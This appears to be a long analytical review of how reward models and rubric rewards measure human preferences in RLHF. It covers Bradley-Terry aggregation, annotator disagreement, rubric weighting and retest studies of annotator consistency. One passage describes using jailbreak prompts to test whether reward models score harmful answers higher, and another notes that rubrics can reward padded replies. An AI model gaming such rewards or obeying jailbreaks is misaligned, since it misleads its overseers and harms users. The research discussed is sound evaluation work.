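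The model can fail to fit the data, as can a reflective model of a questionnaire. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, the odds are 7 to 3 in each case. The model multiplies these odds, so it predicts that A will beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent of the time. A very different result would be evidence against a single hidden score.

### Thurstone's law and item response theory

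The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, the law of comparative judgment. In his account, how good an option seems varies from moment to moment around an average μ (mu), and people choose whichever option seems better at the time. If the variation is normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 1 for each option, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A – μ_B)/√2)

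where Φ (phi) gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. After rescaling, the curve is almost the same as Bradley and Terry's. But Thurstone's general version also lets some options provoke more varied reactions than others, and the Bradley-Terry model can't represent this.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, uses the same curve. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + exp(–(ability – difficulty))). This is the Bradley-Terry equation with the person's ability and the question's difficulty as the two scores being compared. Other versions add a discrimination for each question, which is how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. The Rasch model gives each person a score, as a value survey does, whereas a standard reward model scores only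 the replies, even though people choose between them.

### The quality of a reply or the values of an annotator

Suppose a patient asks an AI model about a frightening diagnosis. Reply A is rated 9 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, and reply B is rated 7 and 8. An annotator who weights accuracy at .8 and warmth at .2 scores A at 7.8 and B at 7.2, and chooses A. An annotator who weights them equally scores A at 6 and B at 7.5, and chooses B. The two annotators agree on the ratings and differ only in how much they value accuracy and warmth. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an ideal preference this way, with weights that also depend on the request and the replies.

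If all annotators weight a reply's attributes the same way, its score can represent its quality by their common standard. If their weights differ, the reply has no single quality score until someone decides whose weights to use. A researcher who wanted to measure the annotators' values would instead use replies with known attributes to estimate each person's weights.

The choices may also reflect the developer's values. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe that annotators generally get detailed instructions about which styles and values to prioritize. They ask whether professional annotators follow those instructions or their own preferences. If annotators follow the instructions perfectly, their agreement with each other shows that the instructions are clear, but not that the annotators hold those values.

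Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind it: each annotator has a preference, the task captures that preference, and combining the answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They accept these assumptions as a reasonable approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are rating, hold stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one plausibly meet these conditions.

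The first condition often fails for words like "helpful". One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a failure of measurement invariance, as with the survey question that made Mexicans think of public safety and Americans think of pensions. Asking the same annotators again won't reveal the problem if each one answers consistently.

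### Where the assumptions came from

Lambert and colleagues trace the idea of scoring preferences back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to consider both how good or bad an outcome is and how likely it is. Jeremy Bentham later argued that pleasures and pains could be weighed against each other, and Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1931) made such ideas quantitative. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which a person's choices can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

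Reinforcement learning took the word "reward" from experiments on animal learning and much of its mathematics from control engineering, where success has a clear definition, such as winning a game or using the least energy. RLHF applies this mathematics to conversation, where success has no clear definition, and uses a model of people's preferences instead.

Lambert and colleagues list four assumptions that RLHF inherited from these fields, namely that preferences exist, that they can all be quantified, that higher reward means better behaviour, and that an optimal solution exists. They distinguish these from "presumptions", which are common practices with less theoretical support. For instance, developers presume that choices between pairs are a suitable basis for human values, that one model can represent many people, and that shifts in preferences with time and context do no harm. They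 also presume that a reward model contains only the preferences in its training data, which is doubtful because developers build reward models from language models already trained on much other text.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem offers limited support for these practices. It applies to one person whose choices are consistent. The gamblers in Slovic's research, who priced one bet higher but chose the other, don't meet that condition. The theorem also provides no way to combine several people's utilities.

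According to Lambert and colleagues, developers judge a reward model by whether it improves the language model they train with it. An improvement is evidence that the reward model's scores are useful, but it doesn't establish what they measure.

### What happens when annotators disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what a Bradley-Terry score represents when annotators have different preferences. The researchers use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, their mood and the standard they were told to apply. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks replies by their Borda count, a reply's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random with equal probability,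 and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score.

Suppose 55 per cent of annotators rank three replies A, B, C, from best to worst, and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 55 per cent of comparisons and also beats C in 55 per cent. B beats C every time. The average win rates are

A: (.55 + .55)/2 = .55

B: (.45 + 1.00)/2 = .725

C: (.45 + 0)/2 = .225

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives scores of about .53 for B, 0 for A and –.99 for C, so B ranks first even though a majority prefers A to B.

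| Comparison | Share who chose the first reply | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 55% | 37% |
| A with C | 55% | 73% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the percentages wrong for all three pairs and predicts the wrong winner for the first. But its predictions give each reply the correct average win rate. For B, the predictions are 63 and 82 per cent, which average 72.5. The best fit always matches these averages, apart from the effect of a small adjustment that keeps scores from growing too large. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the replies by their actual win rates.

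In this example, the average combines two groups of annotators. The first group made 55% of B's comparisons and chose B in half of them. The second made the other 45% and chose B every time. B's overall win rate is therefore .55 × .50 + .45 × 1.00, or .725. No annotator holds a value that corresponds to .725, just as nobody need have a single drinking habit that corresponds to a town's total alcohol intake.

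The ranking depends on which replies are compared. Without reply C, A beats B by 55 to 45 and gets the higher score. When all three replies are compared with each other, A comes first only if its supporters make up more than two-thirds of the annotators. If the developer never compares B with C, A again comes first, and B and C get equal scores because each wins 45 per cent of the time against A, even though every annotator prefers B to C.

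Choosing B is defensible because nobody ranks it last, while 45 per cent rank A last. But a developer who thinks the score measures hidden quality may never notice that the training has applied a voting rule. The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to .45 and A would win with .55.

Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the poorest 20 per cent of users and −1 point to everyone else, because it annoys them. Its average value is then 1.2 points, but 80 per cent of users vote against it. Siththaranjan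 and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The reflective reading is safer if hidden context acts like Thurstone's noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the scores rank replies by average utility if the effects of hidden context are independent and have the same distribution for every reply. Momentary lapses might come close to meeting this requirement, but lasting disagreements about a particular kind of reply do not.

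They also tested a real dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. Then they used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an AI model into answering harmfully, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
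|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined score is a compromise between two standards. The team then trained a model that estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of one. In one version, the replies themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two together. The remaining variation came from hidden context. A developer could use this figure to check whether one score per reply is enough, though it isn't enough to identify what the annotators disagreed about.

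### Rewards that are totals by design

Some developers list what a good reply should contain and add up the results. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. A second language model, the judge, checked whether a reply met each one. The reward is

reward = (w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + … + w_kc_k)/(w_1 + w_2 + … + w_k)

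where c_j is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, .7 for important ones, .3 for optional ones and .9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. It has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. A reply that gets the recommended dose wrong but meets every other criterion would still score 4.3/5.3, or .81, although a doctor might give it zero.

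*RUBAS* (2026) uses a composite score to train AI agents to act safely. It first averages scores on individual criteria into ratings on several dimensions, such as tool use, and then takes a weighted average of those ratings, with weights from 0 to 3.

These rewards are calculated as composites, but that doesn't determine what they represent. *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* (2016) argues that calculating any individual score from a set of answers treats at least some of them as formative, even if the researcher began with a reflective model. A rubric total could therefore define what the developer means by a good reply, or it could estimate a quality that exists apart from the rubric. The weights should reflect each criterion's importance in the first case, and how much it reveals about that quality in the second.

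### Who chooses the weights, and does anyone test them?

Developers often give each type of criterion a fixed weight, as Gunjal and colleagues did, or use the weights supplied with the rubric. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both practices. The weights in *RUBAS* came from comparing training results across different settings. According to *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), earlier researchers chose a scale by rule of thumb and had a language model assign weights on it.

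Researchers test weights mostly by checking whether they improve performance. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with and without parts of the rubric, then scored them on 1,000 medical conversations using rubrics that doctors wrote. The model trained with the full rubric scored 37.2 per cent, and the one trained without the importance labels scored 38.8. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9, so the choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than their weights. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) likewise found that its original weights performed only marginally better than equal ones.

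*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) found that a benchmark's official criterion weights gave lower accuracy than equal weights in four of ten settings and the same accuracy in two. This happens because a criterion's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much the replies differ on it. If every reply meets an essential criterion, its weight can't affect the ranking, while a trivial criterion on which the replies differ can decide it. Edwards made the same objection to formative scores in general. Weights that a small network learned from labelled data did better, but they can overfit.

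Equal weights can also give absurd results. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a reply that names the wrong capital of France beats one that says Paris, because it has a heading and a friendly closing. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) argues that rubrics encourage padding, because they list many things to include and only a few to avoid. It proposes that the judge give more weight to the things to avoid. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that a plain sum ignores how criteria depend on one another. For instance, a reply might earn points for explaining a wrong dose.

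*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a more direct test. It treats the weights as a claim about relative importance and checks whether they rank the criteria in the same order as a panel of experts does. It also calculates how much of its score a reply can keep after failing a criterion the experts consider necessary. In the bicarbonate example, a reply with the wrong dose keeps 81 per cent. This test suits a composite because it checks whether the total matches the intended definition.

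*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) instead searches for the weights that best reproduce the known order of results on a coding task. This is reasonable for predicting those results, but a different outcome might give different weights, as Howell and colleagues warned about formative models.

### Treating criteria as signs of quality

Shen and colleagues explicitly take the reflective view. They assume that one of two replies is truly better and that each criterion favors it more often than not. If three criteria are nearly the same, equal weights count the same evidence three times, so they give correlated criteria less weight. They compared three weighting methods by how often the resulting judge chose the correct or preferred reply on JudgeBench, which contains difficult questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and PPE, which contains human preferences.

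| Weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

The adjusted weights did best every time, but the margins are small. On JudgeBench, the 0.9-point margin for GPT-4o is about three of the 350 pairs. PPE has about 10,200 pairs, so its results are more convincing. The adjustment would still be a mistake if a developer had deliberately included three similar criteria to make safety count for more.

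The team also deletes any criterion that favours a weaker model's replies over a stronger one's, assuming it rewards worse replies. This removes many bad criteria, but it could also remove a good one on which the weaker model does better, such as brevity. Survey researchers take a similar risk when they drop questions that correlate poorly with the rest.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, go further and replace the sum with an item response model. Each criterion has a difficulty and a discrimination, and the reward is the level of quality that best explains which criteria a reply met. Two replies with the same total can therefore get different rewards. They distinguish how much a criterion should count from how much it reveals about quality. In their data, 52 to 81 per cent of criteria gave the same verdict on every reply in a group. A criterion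 requiring a warning against a fatal dose might be one of these, and it would then reveal little about which reply is better, even though the warning is important.

They also checked whether a single quality could account for the verdicts. It explained 73 to 85 per cent of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, and the remainder was concentrated among criteria with similar wording. But when they used a reply's verdicts on the other criteria to predict its verdict on a given one, they could distinguish between a reply that met that criterion and one that failed it only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The criteria do seem to have something in common, but most of what determines a single verdict is specific to that criterion.

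Training with the new reward instead of the usual sum raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points for one language model. The share fell by 0.2 points for a second model and rose by 0.1 for a third. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gain may not be reliable.

In another test, the judge checked only half the criteria, chosen as the most informative for the current replies. The trained model did about as well as one trained on the usual sum of all the criteria, but worse than one trained with the new method on the full rubric. A reflective model predicts a modest loss of precision like this. Under a formative model, omitting a criterion removes part of the reward, but the chosen half could change between sets of replies, so training may have covered most of the parts eventually. Yazdani and colleagues limit their method to rubrics whose criteria all indicate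 one quality, and suggest using several qualities where criteria conflict.

### The same distinction in AI evaluation

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, set out both the reflective and the formative equation for researchers who test AI models. One of their examples is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that includes 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law, so a simple average gives law nearly six times as much influence as chemistry. They see no reason why law should be a better sign of general intelligence, and think it absurd that training a model on legal questions should raise its intelligence. This is a strong objection to treating the average as a reflective measure. The average is legitimate as a composite of exam results, though its weights depend on how many questions each subject happens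 to have. Sühr and colleagues accept benchmarks as a way to rank models.

Safety benchmarks raise the same issue. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks assigned to the same concept often rank models quite differently. This is a problem if each benchmark is supposed to reflect that concept, but less of a problem if the benchmarks cover separate hazards that a developer wants to add up. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether a tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain results on HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into one number. Models with the same overall tendency to refuse still gave different results on a handful of questions, depending on their model family.

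*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a reflective equation for a formative purpose. To build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, it combines many benchmark scores into one number with a latent-variable model from educational testing. The paper calls this model an "aggregator of characteristics", and doesn't need the number to correspond to a single ability inside the AI model.

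## Do people give AI outputs the same rating twice?

An annotator with a settled view of a reply should rate it about the same a week later. Developers seldom check this, because paying someone to rate the same reply twice adds no new example to the training data. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two existing datasets for identical or similar items that the same person had rated more than once. They found many large differences, but their headline figures overstate how many are real contradictions. In smaller studies that repeat a question on purpose, people mostly keep their clear judgements but often reverse close ones.

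### Four kinds of response and four checks

Ghafouri and colleagues expect three kinds of flawed response when their conditions for valid feedback fail. Non-attitudes, which reveal nothing about the annotator's values, and constructed preferences, which reveal something about them but may not carry over to another context, are both familiar from opinion surveys. The third kind is a measurement artifact, an error in the rating itself, such as when the annotator misreads a reply or misunderstands the scale. A genuine preference, by contrast, reflects the annotator's values or tastes, even if these are only half formed.

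The team would discard non-attitudes, reword questions that produce constructed preferences, repair the task when they find artifacts, and train on the genuine preferences. To tell them apart, they propose four checks. The annotator rates the same item again later, rates a reworded version, compares the same two replies in the opposite order, and rates several items that concern the same value. For choices between two replies, the score on each of the first three checks is

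consistency = items answered the same way / items repeated

They count two ratings on a 100-point scale as the same if the gap is within a set limit, such as 15 points. They treat low consistency over time as a sign of non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences.

In their formal model, someone with a genuine preference gives the same answer nearly every time. That is too strict for weak preferences. Someone who prefers reply A on 75 per cent of occasions will repeat their choice only 62.5 per cent of the time (.75² + .25²). The team accepts elsewhere that such a person has a weak preference, and that a developer may reasonably train on it. So a single reversal can't show that an annotator had no view.

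### Similar items, different ratings

The team used PRISM, in which people score AI replies out of 100, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful various requests to an AI model are. The team used software to find similarly worded prompts that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings were inconsistent (20 per cent), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent).

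The PRISM figure mixes repeat ratings of the same reply with ratings of different replies. All but one of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the rest, the annotator may have liked one reply better. The figure is also in doubt because an appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold, instead of 683, with 55 per cent of them inconsistent. The larger count probably includes many different replies to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

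In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and the team judged that four of those seven differ in meaning. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. The team expected people to rate the second as more harmful. Across the four pairs of prompts, about 106 pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction, and another 31 differed by that much in the opposite direction. The team considered the differences in the expected direction correct, yet they make up roughly 44 per cent of the 240 "inconsistencies". The main text defines these categories differently from the appendix, but only the appendix's definitions fit the total of 240.

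The other three pairs of prompts ask for the same thing in different words, and they provide the best evidence in the study. Of the 281 pairs of ratings for these prompts, 71 per cent differed by 15 points or less, 12 per cent by 16 to 30, and 17 per cent by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to the reworded version.

Gaps of more than 30 points were rare (5 per cent) for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, but common for the reactor prompts (24 per cent) and for two questions about finding weaknesses in software (22 per cent). On average, people rated the first reactor prompt 15 points more harmful than the second. The first prompt's mention of ignoring alarms may have frightened people, which would be an effect of wording. They may also have seen the second prompt, about maximizing power output,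 as a less malicious request. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the team recommends independent checks.

### Sorting 44 inconsistent repeats

For a stricter test, the team returned to PRISM and kept only the inconsistent pairs of ratings in which the prompt, reply and AI model were all the same. This left 44 pairs, with an average gap of 35 points. The team then sorted the pairs by the most plausible explanation for the inconsistency.

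| Explanation | Pairs | Example and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 |

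These percentages apply only to large disagreements, because the team selected the 44 pairs for having ratings that differed by at least 15 points. The team doesn't report how many identical repeats received similar ratings, so non-attitudes could be rare overall even though they account for 57 per cent of the large disagreements. The team acknowledges this limit.

The sorting also depends on the team's judgement. They diagnosed a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of any preference a person might have about the content. All 18 pairs about greetings and other generic content ended up in that group. This follows largely from the way the team sorted, though they cite it as support for their categories. Someone might instead be confused about the scale, and give a greeting 100 one day because nothing is wrong with it and 50 on another because it is nothing special.

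The filters also didn't require the earlier conversations to match. One annotator rated the same polite reply to a thank-you message 100 in one conversation and 50 in another, perhaps because one conversation had gone well and the other badly.

Only four of the 44 pairs concerned ethical or political content. The team classed three of these as constructed preferences, one as genuine, and none as non-attitudes. The greetings are therefore weak evidence that annotators lack views on moral questions, the team's main concern.

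### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

To study the consequences, the team measured how much each PluriHarms annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

They split the annotators at the median of this measure. They then repeatedly drew five annotators at random and recorded whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The appendix gives the number as 17 prompts, and as 11 when they removed the more consistent annotators instead. But small panels will sometimes disagree about borderline prompts whoever is on them. The paper doesn't include a comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would show how many of the flips are related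 to inconsistency.

More seriously, this measure involves no repeated ratings. Suppose a theme contains five requests of increasing severity. One annotator rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 (a variance of 800), and another rates all five 100 (a variance of 0). If random sets of each person's ratings have an average variance of 1,000, their inconsistency scores are 0.8 and 0. The first annotator is scored as less consistent, even though they may give exactly the same five ratings next week.

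The "consistent" annotator in this example also has the higher average, 100 against 60. This may help explain why the more consistent half of the real annotators rated content 13 points more harmful than the other half. The team concludes that inconsistency is associated with leniency. Another possibility is that people who draw finer distinctions between harmful requests give fewer of them the maximum rating.

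The 13 points are the gap between consistent and inconsistent annotators, though the abstract presents them as the effect of removing the inconsistent ones. If the two groups are equal in size, removing the inconsistent group would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared two replies to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one of them written with access to personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68 per cent of the time. They chose the same reply in 34 of the 46 cases (74 per cent) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59 per cent) where they had called it "slightly better".

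The gap between strong and slight preferences is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The researchers still took it seriously enough to test their reward model only on strong preferences. Some of the 32 per cent who didn't repeat their choice may have called the replies equal the second time, which is a smaller change than switching to the other reply.

Two rounds of ratings aren't enough to tell whether people lean weakly towards one reply in every comparison, or have firm preferences in some comparisons and guess in the rest. Two rounds of a survey likewise aren't enough to tell whether Converse's or Achen's model of survey answers is right.

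People may be steadier when they describe replies than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two replies on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a delay with the replies in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Giving the same rating twice on a five-point scale is harder than favouring the same reply twice, but 24 cases is a very small sample.

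A language model that follows a fixed scoring procedure can score more consistently than people. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored sections of 50 research papers twice for scientific contribution, and the two rounds had a rank correlation of .89. For the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was .95. According to the paper, this consistency doesn't make the model's scores more accurate, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

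### Close calls in moral choices

The largest retests concern moral choices that researchers collect to guide AI systems, rather than ratings of AI outputs. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks, and every session included the same six pairs of patients, with the details in a new order.

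For each pair, the team measured the share of a person's answers that matched that person's most common answer. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, this share was about 99 per cent for three easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent for three pairs that divided the participants. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would score about 59 per cent on average, so people's answers were far from random even on the pairs that divided them. Still, only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

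The team also estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. People changed their choice more often when the two patients scored closer together under their own weights. For the hard pairs, the rank correlation between this gap in scores and the stability of the choice was .54. We would expect this if people have fairly settled values but face a hard choice, so a reversal needn't mean that they had no values to apply.

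The weights were less stable. Statistical models fitted separately to two of a person's sessions agreed on 83 per cent of possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 78 per cent. Models of an imaginary participant who followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89 per cent, so some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to just 60 answers. The models of different people had less of this error because they were fitted to all of each person's sessions, so the gap between 83 and 78 per cent understates the real difference.

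In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. More than 1,400 people started the study, so those who kept returning may be steadier than ordinary annotators.

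About half the participants had relatively stable answers, and they came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. The developer should use the later answers if they had worked it out and the earlier ones if they were tired, but can't tell which from the choices alone. Less stable participants were also harder to predict, and models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group.

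### When people have reason to change a rating

People sometimes learn something between two ratings. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated their conversations with chatbots, then rated them again about 44 hours later, when they opened a related email. Across 71 conversations, trust ratings changed 40 times, 32 of them downward. In an interview, one participant described repeating ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learning that the policy no longer applied.

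If random error were the only cause, we would expect ratings to rise about as often as they fell, unless the first ratings were already near the top of the scale. The follow-up also reminded people of the conversation and asked whether they would now rate it differently, which may have prompted some changes. But when someone lowers a rating after discovering a mistake, the new rating is better, and a consistency check would wrongly count the change against the annotator.

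People's goals change too. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked computer scientists which steps an AI research assistant should take when writing a report, such as adding a section on datasets. In a follow-up study, users disagreed with some of their past selections because their goals had changed. The team concludes that some users' preferences are inherently unpredictable, and that AI research assistants may always need to let these users clarify what they want. An old choice may therefore not reflect what a person wants now, even if it was a genuine preference at the time.

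### Would better noise models or more attentive annotators be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers can't handle inconsistency just by using richer noise models, such as a Bradley-Terry model with separate parameters for each annotator, because the four kinds of response need different treatment and no extra parameter can recover a preference the annotator never had. They also argue that a standard noise model works poorly when errors lean towards leniency.

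The second reply is weaker. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, present a model that allows for such leanings:

label = true label + item difficulty + annotator's lasting bias + passing error

An extended version of the noise model lets the true label differ between annotators, for subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. But if each annotator labels each item only once, a personal view and a one-off mistake both look like disagreement with the other annotators, and the developer can't tell them apart without repeated labels or strong assumptions. The extended model therefore works best with the same repeated ratings that Ghafouri's team wants to collect.

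Inattention explains some cases, such as the middling score for a reply that only repeated the question, but it doesn't seem to explain them all. Ghafouri's team says that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and that it depends on the wording and the content. The kidney studies support this. Both excluded answers from people who failed attention checks, and Boerstler's team found that people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one hard pair, the median was 8 seconds instead of 6. Careless people would more likely have rushed.

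Even attentive annotators may not remember much about a choice they have just made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI replies and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the next page showed the rejected reply as the one they had picked. Participants did not report 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the reply they had rejected. However, the page showed only one reply and nobody chose again, so the experiment is better evidence about memory than about whether people had a preference. It also doesn't mean that 91 per cent of labels are wrong, because nobody swaps the replies in ordinary annotation.

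To answer the objection about cost, Ghafouri's team estimates that repeating 5 per cent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation task. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model. Without such repeats, developers may not notice inconsistent ratings, because these may barely lower the reward model's accuracy. When Wu deliberately reversed 10 per cent of the labels in a training set, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

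### The annotator who passes every check

In the earlier example, a patient asks an AI model about a frightening diagnosis. Reply A explains the treatments in detail, and reply B offers comfort. One annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative", and rates A at 90 and B at 40. The ratings stay the same if this annotator repeats the task a month later, sees the question reworded, or sees the replies in the opposite order. The annotator also rates other informative replies highly, and so passes all four checks. Another annotator always reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive", rates A at 40 and B at 90, and passes as well.

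The developer gets an average of 65 for both replies. The annotators might agree completely that A is more informative and B more comforting, but the developer may conclude that they want different things for the patient. The developer could train the AI model to suit different users if the annotators disagree about what the patient needs, but should rewrite the question if they only understood the word differently.

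Ghafouri and colleagues recommend tests of item bias, in which researchers match people from two groups on their overall ratings and compare their ratings of a single item. If annotators in one country still rate reply B much higher than matched annotators elsewhere, the reply shows item bias. But the test can't show whether people in that country understand "helpful" differently or care more about comfort. Researchers could find out by asking for separate ratings of information and comfort, or by asking people what they took "helpful" to mean, as Meitinger did with the survey question about social security.

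Ghafouri's team didn't run any of these tests, and none of the retests examined whether annotators in different groups or countries understood the criteria in the same way. In the nearest test, Sühr and colleagues compared language models' answers to a personality test with people's and found that measurement invariance did not hold, so the same score can't be taken to mean the same thing for a person and a model. A developer who replaces human annotators with an AI judge would need to check for the same problem, even if the judge gives identical ratings every time.

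## Which measurement model fits human feedback?

An annotator who gives the same ratings every month may be reporting a settled view or weighing the same considerations in the same way each time, and retests can't distinguish between the two. Researchers have other tests for questionnaires, and these give different results for feedback about facts, tastes and moral questions.

### Four tests on three replies

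Suppose annotators rate three replies from an AI model: a program that sorts a list of names, a joke for a wedding speech, and an answer on whether assisted dying should be legal.

The most basic test is the direction of causation. If someone fixes a bug in the program, annotators who run it should rate it as more correct, more useful and more reliable, but raising the ratings would not fix the bug. This structure is reflective, because the program's quality causes the ratings. A joke has no comparable quality apart from people's reactions, but an annotator's sense of humour can still cause their ratings of many jokes, so those ratings reflect something about the annotator. For the answer on assisted dying, causation could run either way. An annotator might judge its accuracy, fairness and compassion separately and combine them into a verdict, which would be formative. Or they might already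 have a firm view on assisted dying and rate the answer higher on all three because it agrees with them, which would be reflective.

How interchangeable raters and questions are also depends on what is being judged. Two competent testers of the program can replace each other, but two wedding guests can't unless they share a sense of humour, and neither can two annotators with opposed convictions about assisted dying. "Is it correct?" and "Does it work?" are nearly the same question about a program, whereas fairness and compassion are different things. Checkable quality can also be a composite, since a program may sort the names perfectly and still leak them, but each part can be checked factually.

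Dropping an indicator distorts scores most for answers to moral questions. If ten tests check the same sorting function, removing one makes the score only slightly less precise. But suppose one answer on assisted dying scores 80 for accuracy, 40 for fairness and 90 for compassion, and another scores 75, 85 and 65. The second has the higher average, by 75 to 70. Without the fairness question, the first wins by 85 to 70, so the more one-sided answer gets the higher score.

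Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on covariation. In *PRISM-X*, they invited back 530 people who had rated AI replies for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked with four AI models side by side, without knowing which was which. They then ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. The researchers also recorded which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each.

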